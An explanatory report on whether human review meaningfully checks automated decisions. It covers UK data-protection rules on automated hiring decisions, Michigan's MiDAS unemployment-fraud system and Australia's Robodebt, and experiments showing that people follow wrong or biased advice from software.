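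Under Article 22A, a decision is now solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement, which is the test the ICO already used. The decision must still have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, which the ICO thinks is likely in recruitment. Shoosmiths add that anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider whether profiling produced the decision. Fit scores are profiles, so employers who rely on them should expect questions about whether human involvement was meaningful.

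An employer may now make most such decisions on almost any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. One is the employer's own "legitimate interests", if it passes a three-part test that includes weighing those interests against the applicant's. Article 22B still bans decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity and trade union membership, except under narrow conditions. Article 22C contains the safeguards mentioned earlier, including information about the decision, human intervention and a way to contest it. Ministers can declare that particular kinds of processing do or do not count as solely automated or significant, so a government could narrow the protection without a new Act.

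### Review everyone, or automate openly

The employer therefore has two lawful options. It can make sure that a person really considers every applicant, and then the special rules don't apply. Or it can let the software decide, tell applicants so and provide the Article 22C safeguards. The manager in the red, amber and green case has done neither for the red applicants. The ICO also wants employers to treat everyone at the same stage alike, though its report doesn't seem to stop them from automating the first sift openly and having people decide at the next stage.

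An employer that openly automates hiring decisions must do more than mention it in the privacy notice. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* (2026) reports that, under the ICO's draft guidance, people must be told which "specific aspects of their case" influenced the decision. An employer might tell an applicant that her answers about teamwork put her below the cut-off, but a standard email about the high quality of the field would not be enough.

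Volume will probably push employers towards automation. Suppose a company receives 2,000 applications and a manager spends three minutes on each. That takes 100 hours, or more than 13 working days of seven and a half hours. Now suppose that the software marks 300 applicants green, 500 amber and 1,200 red, and that the manager reads all the greens and half the ambers but gives each red five seconds:

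| Score | Applicants | Three minutes for everyone | As in the case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 300 | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Amber | 500 | 25 hours | 12.5 hours |
| Red | 1,200 | 60 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Total | 2,000 | 100 hours | about 29 hours |

The manager saves about 71 hours, 58 of them by not reviewing the people in the red files. The ICO similarly notes that these tools exist to reduce human labour. In one of its examples, 100 jobs attract 10,000 applications, which would take 500 hours to review at three minutes each. Generative AI now makes applications easier to write, which increases the number to review.

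Reviewing only contested rejections would take much less time. If a proper review takes 20 minutes, the company would spend less time on appeals than on reading all 1,200 red files as long as fewer than 180 people, or 15%, appealed. It could also read a random 100 red files each round, which would take five hours and might show that the test was misjudging people. This would help the company fix the test, but the other 1,100 rejections would still be automated. The ICO found only a few employers that regularly checked their outcomes for bias.

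### Is this a good design?

The new law's main benefit is that it lets employers be honest about automation. Shoosmiths note that the old ban gave organisations an incentive to add a person to the process to avoid the ban, which may help explain why so many employers described their software as decision support. An employer that admits to automation must now give applicants reasons and a way to reach a human being, which helps an applicant rated red more than a manager's five-second glance. Automation may also treat people more consistently than a tired manager. In research for the ICO, members of the public accepted that automation could make hiring fairer and were generally comfortable with software that filters CVs, though they worried about new biases and were warier of online behavioural tests.

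Employers still have a reason to pretend that people review the software's decisions, because this lets them avoid explaining how it works, as it could under the Dutch court's reading in the Uber case. Shoosmiths thinks the duty to explain may strongly discourage employers from automating decisions openly. The law therefore works only if somebody checks what hiring managers do.

Like any appeal process, the safeguards also help only people who use them. Most of the privacy information the ICO read was too vague to tell applicants that software had rejected them, and someone who has applied for thirty other jobs may not bother to appeal. It is also unclear what an appeal would require of the employer. Shoosmiths asks whether "human intervention" means that a person must make the decision afresh, or whether the employer could have a person check the settings and then run the software again,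 which could easily repeat the mistake.

If the employer refuses, the applicant can complain to the ICO, but the ICO may not act. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics accuse the ICO of ignoring thousands of complaints and are threatening legal action. The ICO did, however, start its recruitment inquiry without waiting for applicants to complain. Unions took part in the ICO's roundtable, but they can do less for applicants than they did for Uber's drivers, because most applicants are not yet employees and a collective agreement at the firm will usually not cover them.

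On balance, the new design looks better for applicants than the old ban only when the employer admits to automating decisions.

### How councils apply the test

Public bodies have to apply the same test when software helps them allocate housing or benefits. Shoosmiths' report for London's councils, which describes the law just before the new articles took effect, considers four situations: an officer corrects a model during training, a board chooses which tool to buy, an officer checks the output about a particular resident, and a resident complains that an output is wrong.

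Training or buying the tool does not directly trigger the rules on automated decisions, just as designing a fit score does not count as reviewing an applicant. An officer's check of individual outputs may be the only thing that keeps a decision from being solely automated, so the quality of that check matters. Shoosmiths cite an Austrian case in which the court gave weight to the fact that the organisation trained advisers to make independent assessments, kept records and discussed outcomes with the people concerned. When a resident complains, the council must work out whether she is asking for human review or objecting to the use of her data.

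When a council uses data for a public task, residents can object. The council must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue, and somebody has to consider whether it can. This applies even if the original decision was not solely automated. Councils also have an equality duty that they cannot delegate. In a 2020 case about facial recognition, the Court of Appeal held that a police force could not meet this duty by pointing to a manufacturer that kept its system's details secret. A council that buys a scoring tool could face the same difficulty.

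The new law allows councils to automate more, but the government's *AI Playbook*, a voluntary guide for civil servants, still says that services affecting people's legal rights should use AI only to support a human decision-maker. In 2023 the ICO had no concerns about automation in benefits and housing, largely because it found no decisions made without human involvement. The recruitment inquiry is a reason to examine again what the people involved in those decisions do.

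### The guidance and the code

The ICO published its draft guidance on the new articles alongside the recruitment report, and the consultation on it closed on 29 May 2026. The final version had not appeared by mid-November. The ICO's *Technology* page, a timetable of guidance in preparation, first gave the publication date as spring 2026 and, in a later version, as winter 2026. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still calls the guidance on AI and automated decisions "forthcoming".

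Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to write a statutory code on AI but add no duties for employers, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. Courts will have to take the finished code into account in relevant cases, and the regulator will have to consider it when enforcing the law. Mondaq does not expect the code to take effect before 2027. A&O Shearman's *ICO Launches Call For Evidence On Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the regulator was still gathering evidence for it in November. In the meantime, employers have to comply with the articles, and the maximum fine is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

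## Michigan: fraud findings against the unemployed

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to look for fraud by people claiming benefits, decide who had committed it and collect the money. The people it accused could appeal, but many of them learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages. The agency later re-examined 62,784 of the fraud findings and reversed about 70% of them.

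### From mismatched records to seized wages

Under Michigan law, a person commits benefit fraud if she intentionally misstates or leaves out something important and is overpaid as a result. MiDAS could not determine what anyone intended, but it produced fraud findings anyway. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described how it did so in his *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, a ruling in a case brought by Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants.

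The software compared people's benefit records with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to break those wages down by week. If an employer didn't, the software divided the quarter's pay equally among its 13 weeks. In a later appeal, a dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who draws benefits in January, then starts a job and earns $1,300 in March (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The software credits her with $100 for every week of the quarter, so she appears to have hidden earnings in January. A real claimant, Khadija Cole, had supposedly earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks.

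MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. For the second question, she had to choose from eight answers. If she ticked "I needed the money", the software found that she had committed fraud, even if she had just denied giving false information on purpose. It did the same if she answered that someone else had filed her claim or reported for her. Four other answers led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding, and only "Other" took her out of the automatic process.

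Claimants had 10 days to answer a questionnaire online or 14 by post, and MiDAS treated a missing reply as proof that they had knowingly deceived the agency. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automated fraud findings it reviewed arose because the claimant had not replied. MiDAS searched records going back six years, so it sent many questionnaires to people who had stopped claiming long before and had no reason to check their benefit accounts. The agency's emails told them to check their accounts but did not mention fraud. The agency also sent letters to old addresses, and kept using those addresses after the post office returned the letters.

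A person found guilty had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty, with interest of 1% a month. The penalty was twice the amount of the benefits if that amount was under $500, and usually four times if it was more. Cahoo's alleged overpayment was $7,095 and her penalty was $28,380. She had 30 days to appeal. After that period, the agency could take a claimant's tax refunds and, if they did not cover the debt, part of the claimant's wages.

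### Who had to prove what

The agency treated an averaged wage as evidence of overpayment and an unanswered form as evidence of intent, although it should have had to prove both. This left claimants to disprove them. To do so, they had to know about the accusation and might need weekly pay records from jobs they had left years earlier. The agency itself later had trouble getting such records from employers.

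Some of what Michigan did is defensible. Claimants had agreed to keep their contact details up to date, and Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread. Averaging is a reasonable way to choose whom to investigate. Lawson saw nothing inherently wrong with that use, but he objected to fraud findings based on averaging alone. A failure to reply is similarly weak evidence of fraud, because people who have moved and people who are ignoring the agency both fail to reply.

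CSG Government Solutions, which advised the state on the project, recommended automation partly to "reverse" a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the consequences too harsh for claimants. In hindsight, that reluctance looks like good judgement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, CSG suggested that MiDAS recommend a result and an examiner review it. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, which would have discouraged overrides in much the way that Sterz and colleagues warn about.

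The agency allowed the software to issue findings without review. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed its policy group, testified that he had advised against the rules that produced fraud findings and that his superiors had not acted on his advice. The director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then claimants had sued in federal court. In September the U.S. Department of Labor told her that an automated system may not make such findings, but she replied that her staff could find no rule against it (the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* recounts the exchange). In November the department formally concluded that Michigan had broken federal law.

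### The re-examination

The figure most often quoted about MiDAS is an error rate of 93%. It comes from the first batch of cases that the state re-examined. Of 22,427 fraud findings, it decided that 20,965 were wrong, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports. The agency then widened the review and gave its final totals in August 2017, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

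| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most of these cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to cheat. The fourfold penalty applied only to fraud, so the reversals still made a large difference. The agency was also reviewing its own work. Its reviewers overturned every finding based on an unanswered questionnaire, but they were correcting an unlawful rule, which did not require them to establish that each person was honest.

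### Did investigators make fewer mistakes?

Investigators may have reduced the error rate, but good reviewing is unlikely to explain why the rate in the table is about half as high when people were involved. Suppose the investigators had received the same mix of cases that the software decided alone, with 85 people wrongly suspected for every 15 rightly suspected. For only 44% of their fraud findings to be wrong, they would have had to clear about 73 of the 85 while still finding fraud in all 15 of the other cases. Michigan's staff had little chance of reviewing that well, because the agency gave them the same decision rules as the software.

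The two groups of cases probably differed from the start. Unanswered questionnaires may have been more common among the cases that software decided alone, in which case the blanket reversal of findings based on them would explain part of the gap. The agency may also have sent investigators the cases with stronger evidence. The line between the groups is also uncertain. During the federal litigation, the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of its fraud findings might have been automated in the sense the claimants meant. Its own review put 40,195 cases in the software-only group, or 59% of a total that includes the 4,955 cases resolved on appeal.

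Individual case files show why it is hard to tell whether a person or the software made a decision. MiDAS logged each step under an employee's name, or under "batch" if the software had done it. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened the file, but the log lists the final steps under "batch", seconds apart and between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless testified that an examiner had made the decision.

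Michelle Davison's file has employees' names beside almost every step. In December 2014 she phoned the agency and gave her new address, a homeless shelter in Flint. The agency did not resend the questionnaire, and about two weeks after her call it found that she had committed fraud. An examiner swore that he had decided the case on the information available and that his manager had approved it. Some facts weakened Davison's case, since her memory of her earlier address was hazy and someone had often logged in to her online account. But the finding that the examiner and his manager approved was based on her failure to respond, and she won her appeal in 2017.

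*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the cases with staff involvement, gives reasons for 6,872 reversals. Averaged wages accounted for 72% of them. In another 15%, roughly 1,000 cases, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something new. In 5% there had been no overpayment, so there could not have been fraud. Investigators would have found some of these errors if they had reached the claimant or checked that she owed anything. The child-welfare workers mentioned earlier, who often caught badly miscalculated scores, could draw on the phone call and other records. Michigan's investigators often had only a mismatch, an average and an unanswered form, so they lacked information beyond the software's output, which a real review requires.

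### Why appeals caught so little

The 4,955 cases resolved on appeal were about 7% of the total, but claimants who did appeal had a reasonable chance of success. In the year to September 2016, administrative judges reversed or changed 41% of the agency decisions appealed to them, including those unrelated to fraud. The agency noted that hearings often brought out facts it had not seen.

But a claimant had to find out about the decision within 30 days, understand three letters that did not refer to one another, and work out what she had supposedly done. If she called the number on the letters, she would probably not get through, since state auditors found that staff left more than 90% of calls unanswered. According to the dissenting judge, people who reached a hearing got no information about the case against them.

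In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June, before anyone had considered his evidence. In September it read the evidence, declared its earlier findings "null and void" and returned the money (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, Michigan Supreme Court, 2022).

### Nine years to a settlement

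Bauserman and two other claimants sued the agency in 2015 for taking people's property without a fair process. The courts spent the next seven years on whether the claimants had sued in time and whether they could claim damages. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the time limit ran from the day the state first took someone's money, so Bauserman's claim could proceed but that of another claimant, Karl Williams, could not. In July 2022 the court held by four votes to three that people could claim damages from the state for violating its constitution in this way.

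The state agreed to pay $20 million that October, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024. About 3,200 people shared the money (Bridge Michigan, 2024), an average of roughly $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. But the agency said about 40,000 people had been wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023), so only about 8% of them received a share.

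Many of the others had never paid anything, or had already received refunds. The agency was returning $20.8 million as a result of its review. But the settlement also left out people whom the state had harmed early. The Michigan Star's *Michigan Court Approves $20 Million Unemployment Fraud Settlement* (2023) explains that it covered only people whose cases had begun with automatic adjudication and from whom the state had first collected on or after 9 March 2015. The cut-off seems to follow from the six-month limit on suing. The state began taking Mendyk's wages and tax refund in May 2014, so she would apparently have been too late, although she says she heard of the fraud findings only in 2017.

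She was one of the claimants in Cahoo's federal case, which went worse. Lawson found strong evidence that MiDAS had denied people a fair process, but in December 2020 he refused to let the five claimants sue on behalf of the thousands of others affected. Some people had received the letters and others had not, and the amount of human involvement varied, so he thought the courts would have to examine each case separately.

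In 2023 a federal appeals court gave Moffett-Massey and Geskey immunity. American officials are generally liable for damages only if they violate a right that earlier cases have clearly established. The majority agreed that MiDAS was hard to defend as policy, but noted that the state had taken these claimants' money months or years after sending notices and offering an appeal. No earlier case clearly forbade that. The dissenting judge argued that the injury occurred when the agency found the claimants guilty, and that a jury should decide whether its questionnaire had given them a fair chance to respond. Under the majority's reasoning, the right to appeal helped protect the officials responsible for the forms, even though none of these claimants had used it within the 30 days. By the time of the ruling, Cahoo, Mendyk and Cole had filed for bankruptcy.

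Michigan now bars fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer has identified. In 2024 the state agreed to a separate $55 million settlement over debt collection with people it had ordered to repay benefits before it had dealt with their protests or appeals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024).

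### Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. Its welfare agency compared benefit records with annual earnings from the tax office. Before then, staff who saw a mismatch had often asked the employer for pay records. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they couldn't, the agency spread their annual earnings evenly over the fortnights of the year and billed them for any apparent overpayment. As a result, people with irregular work could be billed for money they did not owe.

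The government conceded in court in 2019 that a debt based on this averaging had no proper legal basis. It then refunded or cancelled such debts and added A$112 million in compensation to settle a class action. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers used the evidence it uncovered to reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to the Federal Court's approval.

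The Commission also called for a legal framework for automated government decisions, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. A narrower change, passed that year, takes effect on 10 December 2026. It will require organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or contribute substantially to, decisions that significantly affect people. It does not give those people a right to human review of the decision.

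## Experiments on how often people follow wrong advice from software

Michigan's case files cannot show how far its software misled the investigators, because nobody knows what they would have decided without it. Experiments are better suited to this question because researchers plant the errors, so they know which advice is wrong and can compare people who received it with people who did not. But nobody in an experiment is about to lose a job or a benefit, so experiments are better evidence of why people follow wrong advice than of how often a particular office will do so.

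### A flight simulator with a fallible assistant

Much of this research grew out of aviation. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their NASA colleague Mark Burdick published an experiment in which people monitored a simulated flight with or without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of the two conditions. Without such a comparison, researchers can't tell whether someone who missed a problem that the computer didn't flag was relying on the computer or was inattentive and would have missed it anyway.

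In the experiment Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, eighty students each completed eight sessions of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were 100 of these events.

Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid was good but fallible, and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others, but the correct answer was on the same screen each time.

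Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing 41% of the events it did not flag, compared with 3% of the same events for students without it. They also made errors of commission, following 65% of the aid's wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all of them. The 65% has no comparison group because students without the aid received no wrong instructions.

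Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.7 events on average, against 83.7 for the others. Skitka's averages allow a breakdown of the errors:

| What the aid did | Events | Errors by students with the aid | Errors by students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct instructions | 88 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Gave wrong instructions | 6 | 3.9 | about 0 |
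| Total | 100 | 11.3 | 16.3 |

The aid prevented about eleven errors and caused about six. But the students added very little to the aid. The error rate was 12% for the aid alone and 11.3% with a student checking it. The students corrected 47% of the aid's errors (*d* in the earlier formula) and went wrong on nearly 6% of the events it had right (*f*). An employer who compares reviewers using software with reviewers working alone may conclude that the combination works well, when nearly all of the improvement comes from the software.

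The students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so they did not follow it out of a belief that it was infallible. Students who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds. This is a correlation among 39 people who were questioned after the task, so those who had relied on the aid may just have been describing what they did.

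Professional pilots also followed wrong messages. Aviation Today reports on simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. In a questionnaire after the flight, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would be safer. Reviewers' own accounts of how they treat software alerts are evidently unreliable.

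### Choosing candidates on biased advice

The students in the simulator could check the aid against a gauge that was always right, but a hiring manager has no such check. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when software favours candidates of one race and a person makes the final choice.

The researchers recruited Americans online and analysed the choices of 528 of them. Each participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. The 16 occupations ranged from nurse practitioner and sales engineer to housekeeper and usher. Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these were White men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's assigned group. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated race. The fifth candidate's CV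 belonged to a different occupation, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Every remaining choice therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using real software, and varied how biased they were. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates at the rate three language models had in a simulated CV search, or favoured non-White candidates at that rate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Each participant chose once without advice, then three times with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in random order.

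The table compares how often the advice favoured White candidates with how often participants chose a White majority.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: choices | Low-paid jobs: advice | Low-paid jobs: choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, for other candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
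| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, for other candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants showed no clear racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices showed no statistically significant difference from the recommendations. Participants measurably resisted only severely biased advice, and even then they went against it in just 9% to 15% of choices. The often-quoted figure of 90% applies to severe bias in well-paid jobs.

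Some of this has a fairly innocent explanation. The four serious candidates were equally good by design, so a participant who had to leave one out had no strong reason to choose one man over another. Using the recommendation to break the tie did not make the selection any worse. The CVs contained no evidence that the advice was wrong about anyone, so this is not quite automation bias as the flight experiment measured it. Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would pass over a clearly better candidate because of a software recommendation.

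The result still counts against human review as a protection against discrimination. Each tie-break may be reasonable, but if the software always breaks ties the same way, one group gets fewer interviews. An audit of the recommendations for a hundred vacancies would reveal the pattern, but Wilson and colleagues note that independent audits of hiring software are very rare.

The participants were online workers who earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of the original trials, which suggests that some were reading quickly. The researchers dropped those trials, and then another 429 because they had set the proportions of some recommendations wrongly. The trial without advice always came first, so participants may have grown tired or more practised by the time advice appeared. Experienced recruiters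 might do better, although hiring experience did not help to predict choices within the sample.

A low opinion of the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates. Among those who called the advice unimportant, choices shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias followed American stereotypes, with White men recommended for well-paid jobs and other men for low-paid ones. When the bias was reversed, their choices shifted by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people found the familiar bias easier to notice.

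Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards. This test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into paired categories, here race and social status. Employers often use such tests in bias training. Taking the test first seemed to make choices about 13% less stereotyped. For example, preference for Black candidates in well-paid jobs rose by 13.0%, and preference for Hispanic candidates rose by 12.7%.

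That result is weaker evidence for a remedy than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Participants' test scores also did not help to predict their choices, so it is unclear how taking the test would have changed those choices. Participants who had just answered questions about race and status may have guessed what the study was about. Making fewer stereotyped choices is also different from resisting software, because when the advice favoured Black candidates for well-paid jobs, a participant whose choices became less stereotyped would have followed it more.

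### Would people follow a human adviser just as readily?

Neither of these experiments compared software with a human adviser. People might accept a wrong recommendation from a colleague just as often, in which case the problem would be how people respond to advice in general.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which more than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed student work that carried a deliberately wrong grade. All the teachers saw the same work, but the researchers told some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. They also varied whether the grade was too harsh or too lenient. They measured how unfair the grade remained after the teacher revised it, which they called the grading fairness gap.

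Teachers corrected lenient grades at similar rates whether or not the grades carried the AI label. For harsh grades, Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the label widened the fairness gap by 22%, meaning that the average grade stayed further from a fair one when teachers thought software had given it. The 22% is not the share of teachers who deferred to the software.

Megalokonomou's explanation is that people take strictness in an AI system as a sign of competence. If she is right, human review is weakest when the person affected most needs it. A pupil with an unfairly low grade is in much the same position as the job applicant whom software wrongly rates red. An audit that counted overly harsh and overly lenient grades together would understate the harm to that pupil.

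Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Yet many employers would probably pick such people to supervise new software. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, points to another mismatch, between the teachers' stated distrust of AI and what they did with its grades. The pilots who knew that a fire message needed confirmation showed a similar mismatch.

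The experiment tested what teachers did when they believed an AI system had produced a grade. The grades did not come from a current language model, whose mistakes might be easier or harder to spot and might come with a persuasive written justification.

Experiments on public-sector decisions in the Netherlands tested whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that an algorithm had made it and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias in this sense. A second experiment found the same, but it also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher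 belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, appeared whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The selective pattern is less well established than the lack of general deference. The researchers did not find the selective pattern when they repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants, soon after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on childcare benefits. They suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

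The Greek and Dutch results are not easy to reconcile. They come from different countries and involve different tasks, and an AI system that marks an essay may seem more authoritative than one that predicts a teacher's performance. But both show that the content of the advice matters.

Snow's interviews with front-line officials, reported in *From satisficing to artificing*, were more encouraging. The officials most often combined an algorithm's output with their own judgement, less often ignored it, and rarely deferred to it. They knew their cases and had more to go on than a four-minute look at a screen. But interviews record what people believe they do, which may not match what they do, and the pilots also gave sensible answers.

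### Warnings, training and a second person

The students in the 1999 experiment followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had been warned that the instructions could be wrong. Ignorance of that possibility therefore doesn't fully explain why people follow wrong advice, and a warning alone was not enough to prevent it.

Skitka tried stronger measures in a second experiment with 144 students. She told some that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must check every one. A third group received the same order and a short lesson on errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The first group followed 64% of the wrong instructions, the second 55% and the third 43%. Only the lesson made a statistically clear difference, cutting these errors by about a third compared with the first group.

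The lesson had no effect on errors of omission, perhaps because people can check a wrong instruction but have no particular reason to look when the software gives none. In an office, reviewers might need a routine for opening cases that the software has not flagged.

Two cheaper measures, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen and adding a second crew member, made no difference. The second person shared responsibility for monitoring the flight but also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through, as a busy colleague might have other files. Employers should therefore be careful about relying on a rule like Uber's, under which two employees had to agree before closing an account. The second reviewer may add little if both look mainly at the same fraud flag, or if each assumes that the other has checked the trips.

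*Check the box!* (2023) applied similar ideas to hiring. Its 93 participants, mostly students in Austria, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, with three planted errors for each job. It overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

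One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems made errors and that checking the ratings was essential. A third read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

| Instructions | Detailed pages opened, first job | Correct choices out of 5, first job | Correct choices out of 5, second job | Rating of own decisions, out of 5 |
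|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 | 4.46 | 3.72 |
| Warning about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Notice of responsibility | 10.5 | 4.16 | 4.19 | 4.16 |

The warning nearly doubled the number of detailed pages people opened for the first job, and they rated their own decisions more highly. But they did not choose significantly more of the right applicants. An employer who relied on managers' ratings of their own decisions would wrongly conclude that the warning had worked.

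The extra checking might help on a harder task. The average score in this experiment was already above four out of five, which left little room for improvement, and with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Across all the groups, people who opened more of the detailed pages tended to choose better, but careful people may both check more and choose better whatever instructions they receive.

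Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, is more pessimistic, citing research in which warning people that an AI system was biased did not help them avoid its effects. Skitka's result leaves open the possibility that training could help if it describes particular mistakes and how to avoid them. Megalokonomou likewise argues that teachers need to learn how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and her team is developing a course to teach this.

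### Making reviewers answer for decisions

In *Check the box!*, telling participants that they were responsible did not lead to significantly more checking or better choices. This is awkward for employers who hope to satisfy the law by telling managers that they make the final decision.

*Check the box!* recounts earlier flight experiments in which people made responsible for their overall performance or accuracy checked the automated advice more often and made fewer errors. The paper offers two possible reasons why its own result differed. One is that responsibility improves decisions only when people have to account for how they decided, not just for the outcome. This does not fit the flight experiments very well, since overall performance is an outcome. The other, which seems more persuasive, is that people in a laboratory already expect someone to evaluate them, so an additional notice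 changes little.

In many workplaces nobody evaluates the reviewer. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports on a March 2026 paper about service workers who did not check AI-generated content, mainly because no one was paying attention to the errors. Axios also notes that checking can use up the hours the software was supposed to save.

Asking a manager about specific files would probably help more than telling her she is responsible. Her employer could pick ten rejected applicants each month and ask what she read before rejecting them. This would also produce the records of review that Uber lacked in court. None of these experiments tested this, so its effect on errors is unknown.

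### Explanations, deciding first and planted errors

Explanations of software's advice seem to help reviewers find flaws in some cases and make wrong advice more convincing in others. Wilson and colleagues surveyed earlier research and found that explanations reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but the benefit depended on the type of explanation and was greater when the task was difficult. In the used-car experiment, written explanations did not help people correct a larger share of the system's mistakes.

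Showing more detailed information did not help much either. In *Check the box!*, half the participants saw a single matching score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well, perhaps because both could open the same underlying pages.

Another approach is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the software's. A manager who has already put an applicant on her shortlist will at least notice if the software rates him red. *Check the box!* cites an experiment in which people who examined candidates before receiving an automated ranking were more satisfied with their decisions, and felt more capable, than people who saw the ranking first. But being satisfied with a decision doesn't make it accurate, as the warned participants in Austria demonstrated. Deciding first also takes as long as deciding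 without software, and it could increase both *d* and *f*, since reviewers who have committed to a view may reject good advice as well as bad.

Letting people experience the software's errors has better support. *Check the box!* cites several experiments on industrial process control in which participants who had encountered failures during training relied on the system less when they used it later. The paper also proposes planting errors in the system during ordinary work and pointing them out when reviewers miss them, but it did not test this.

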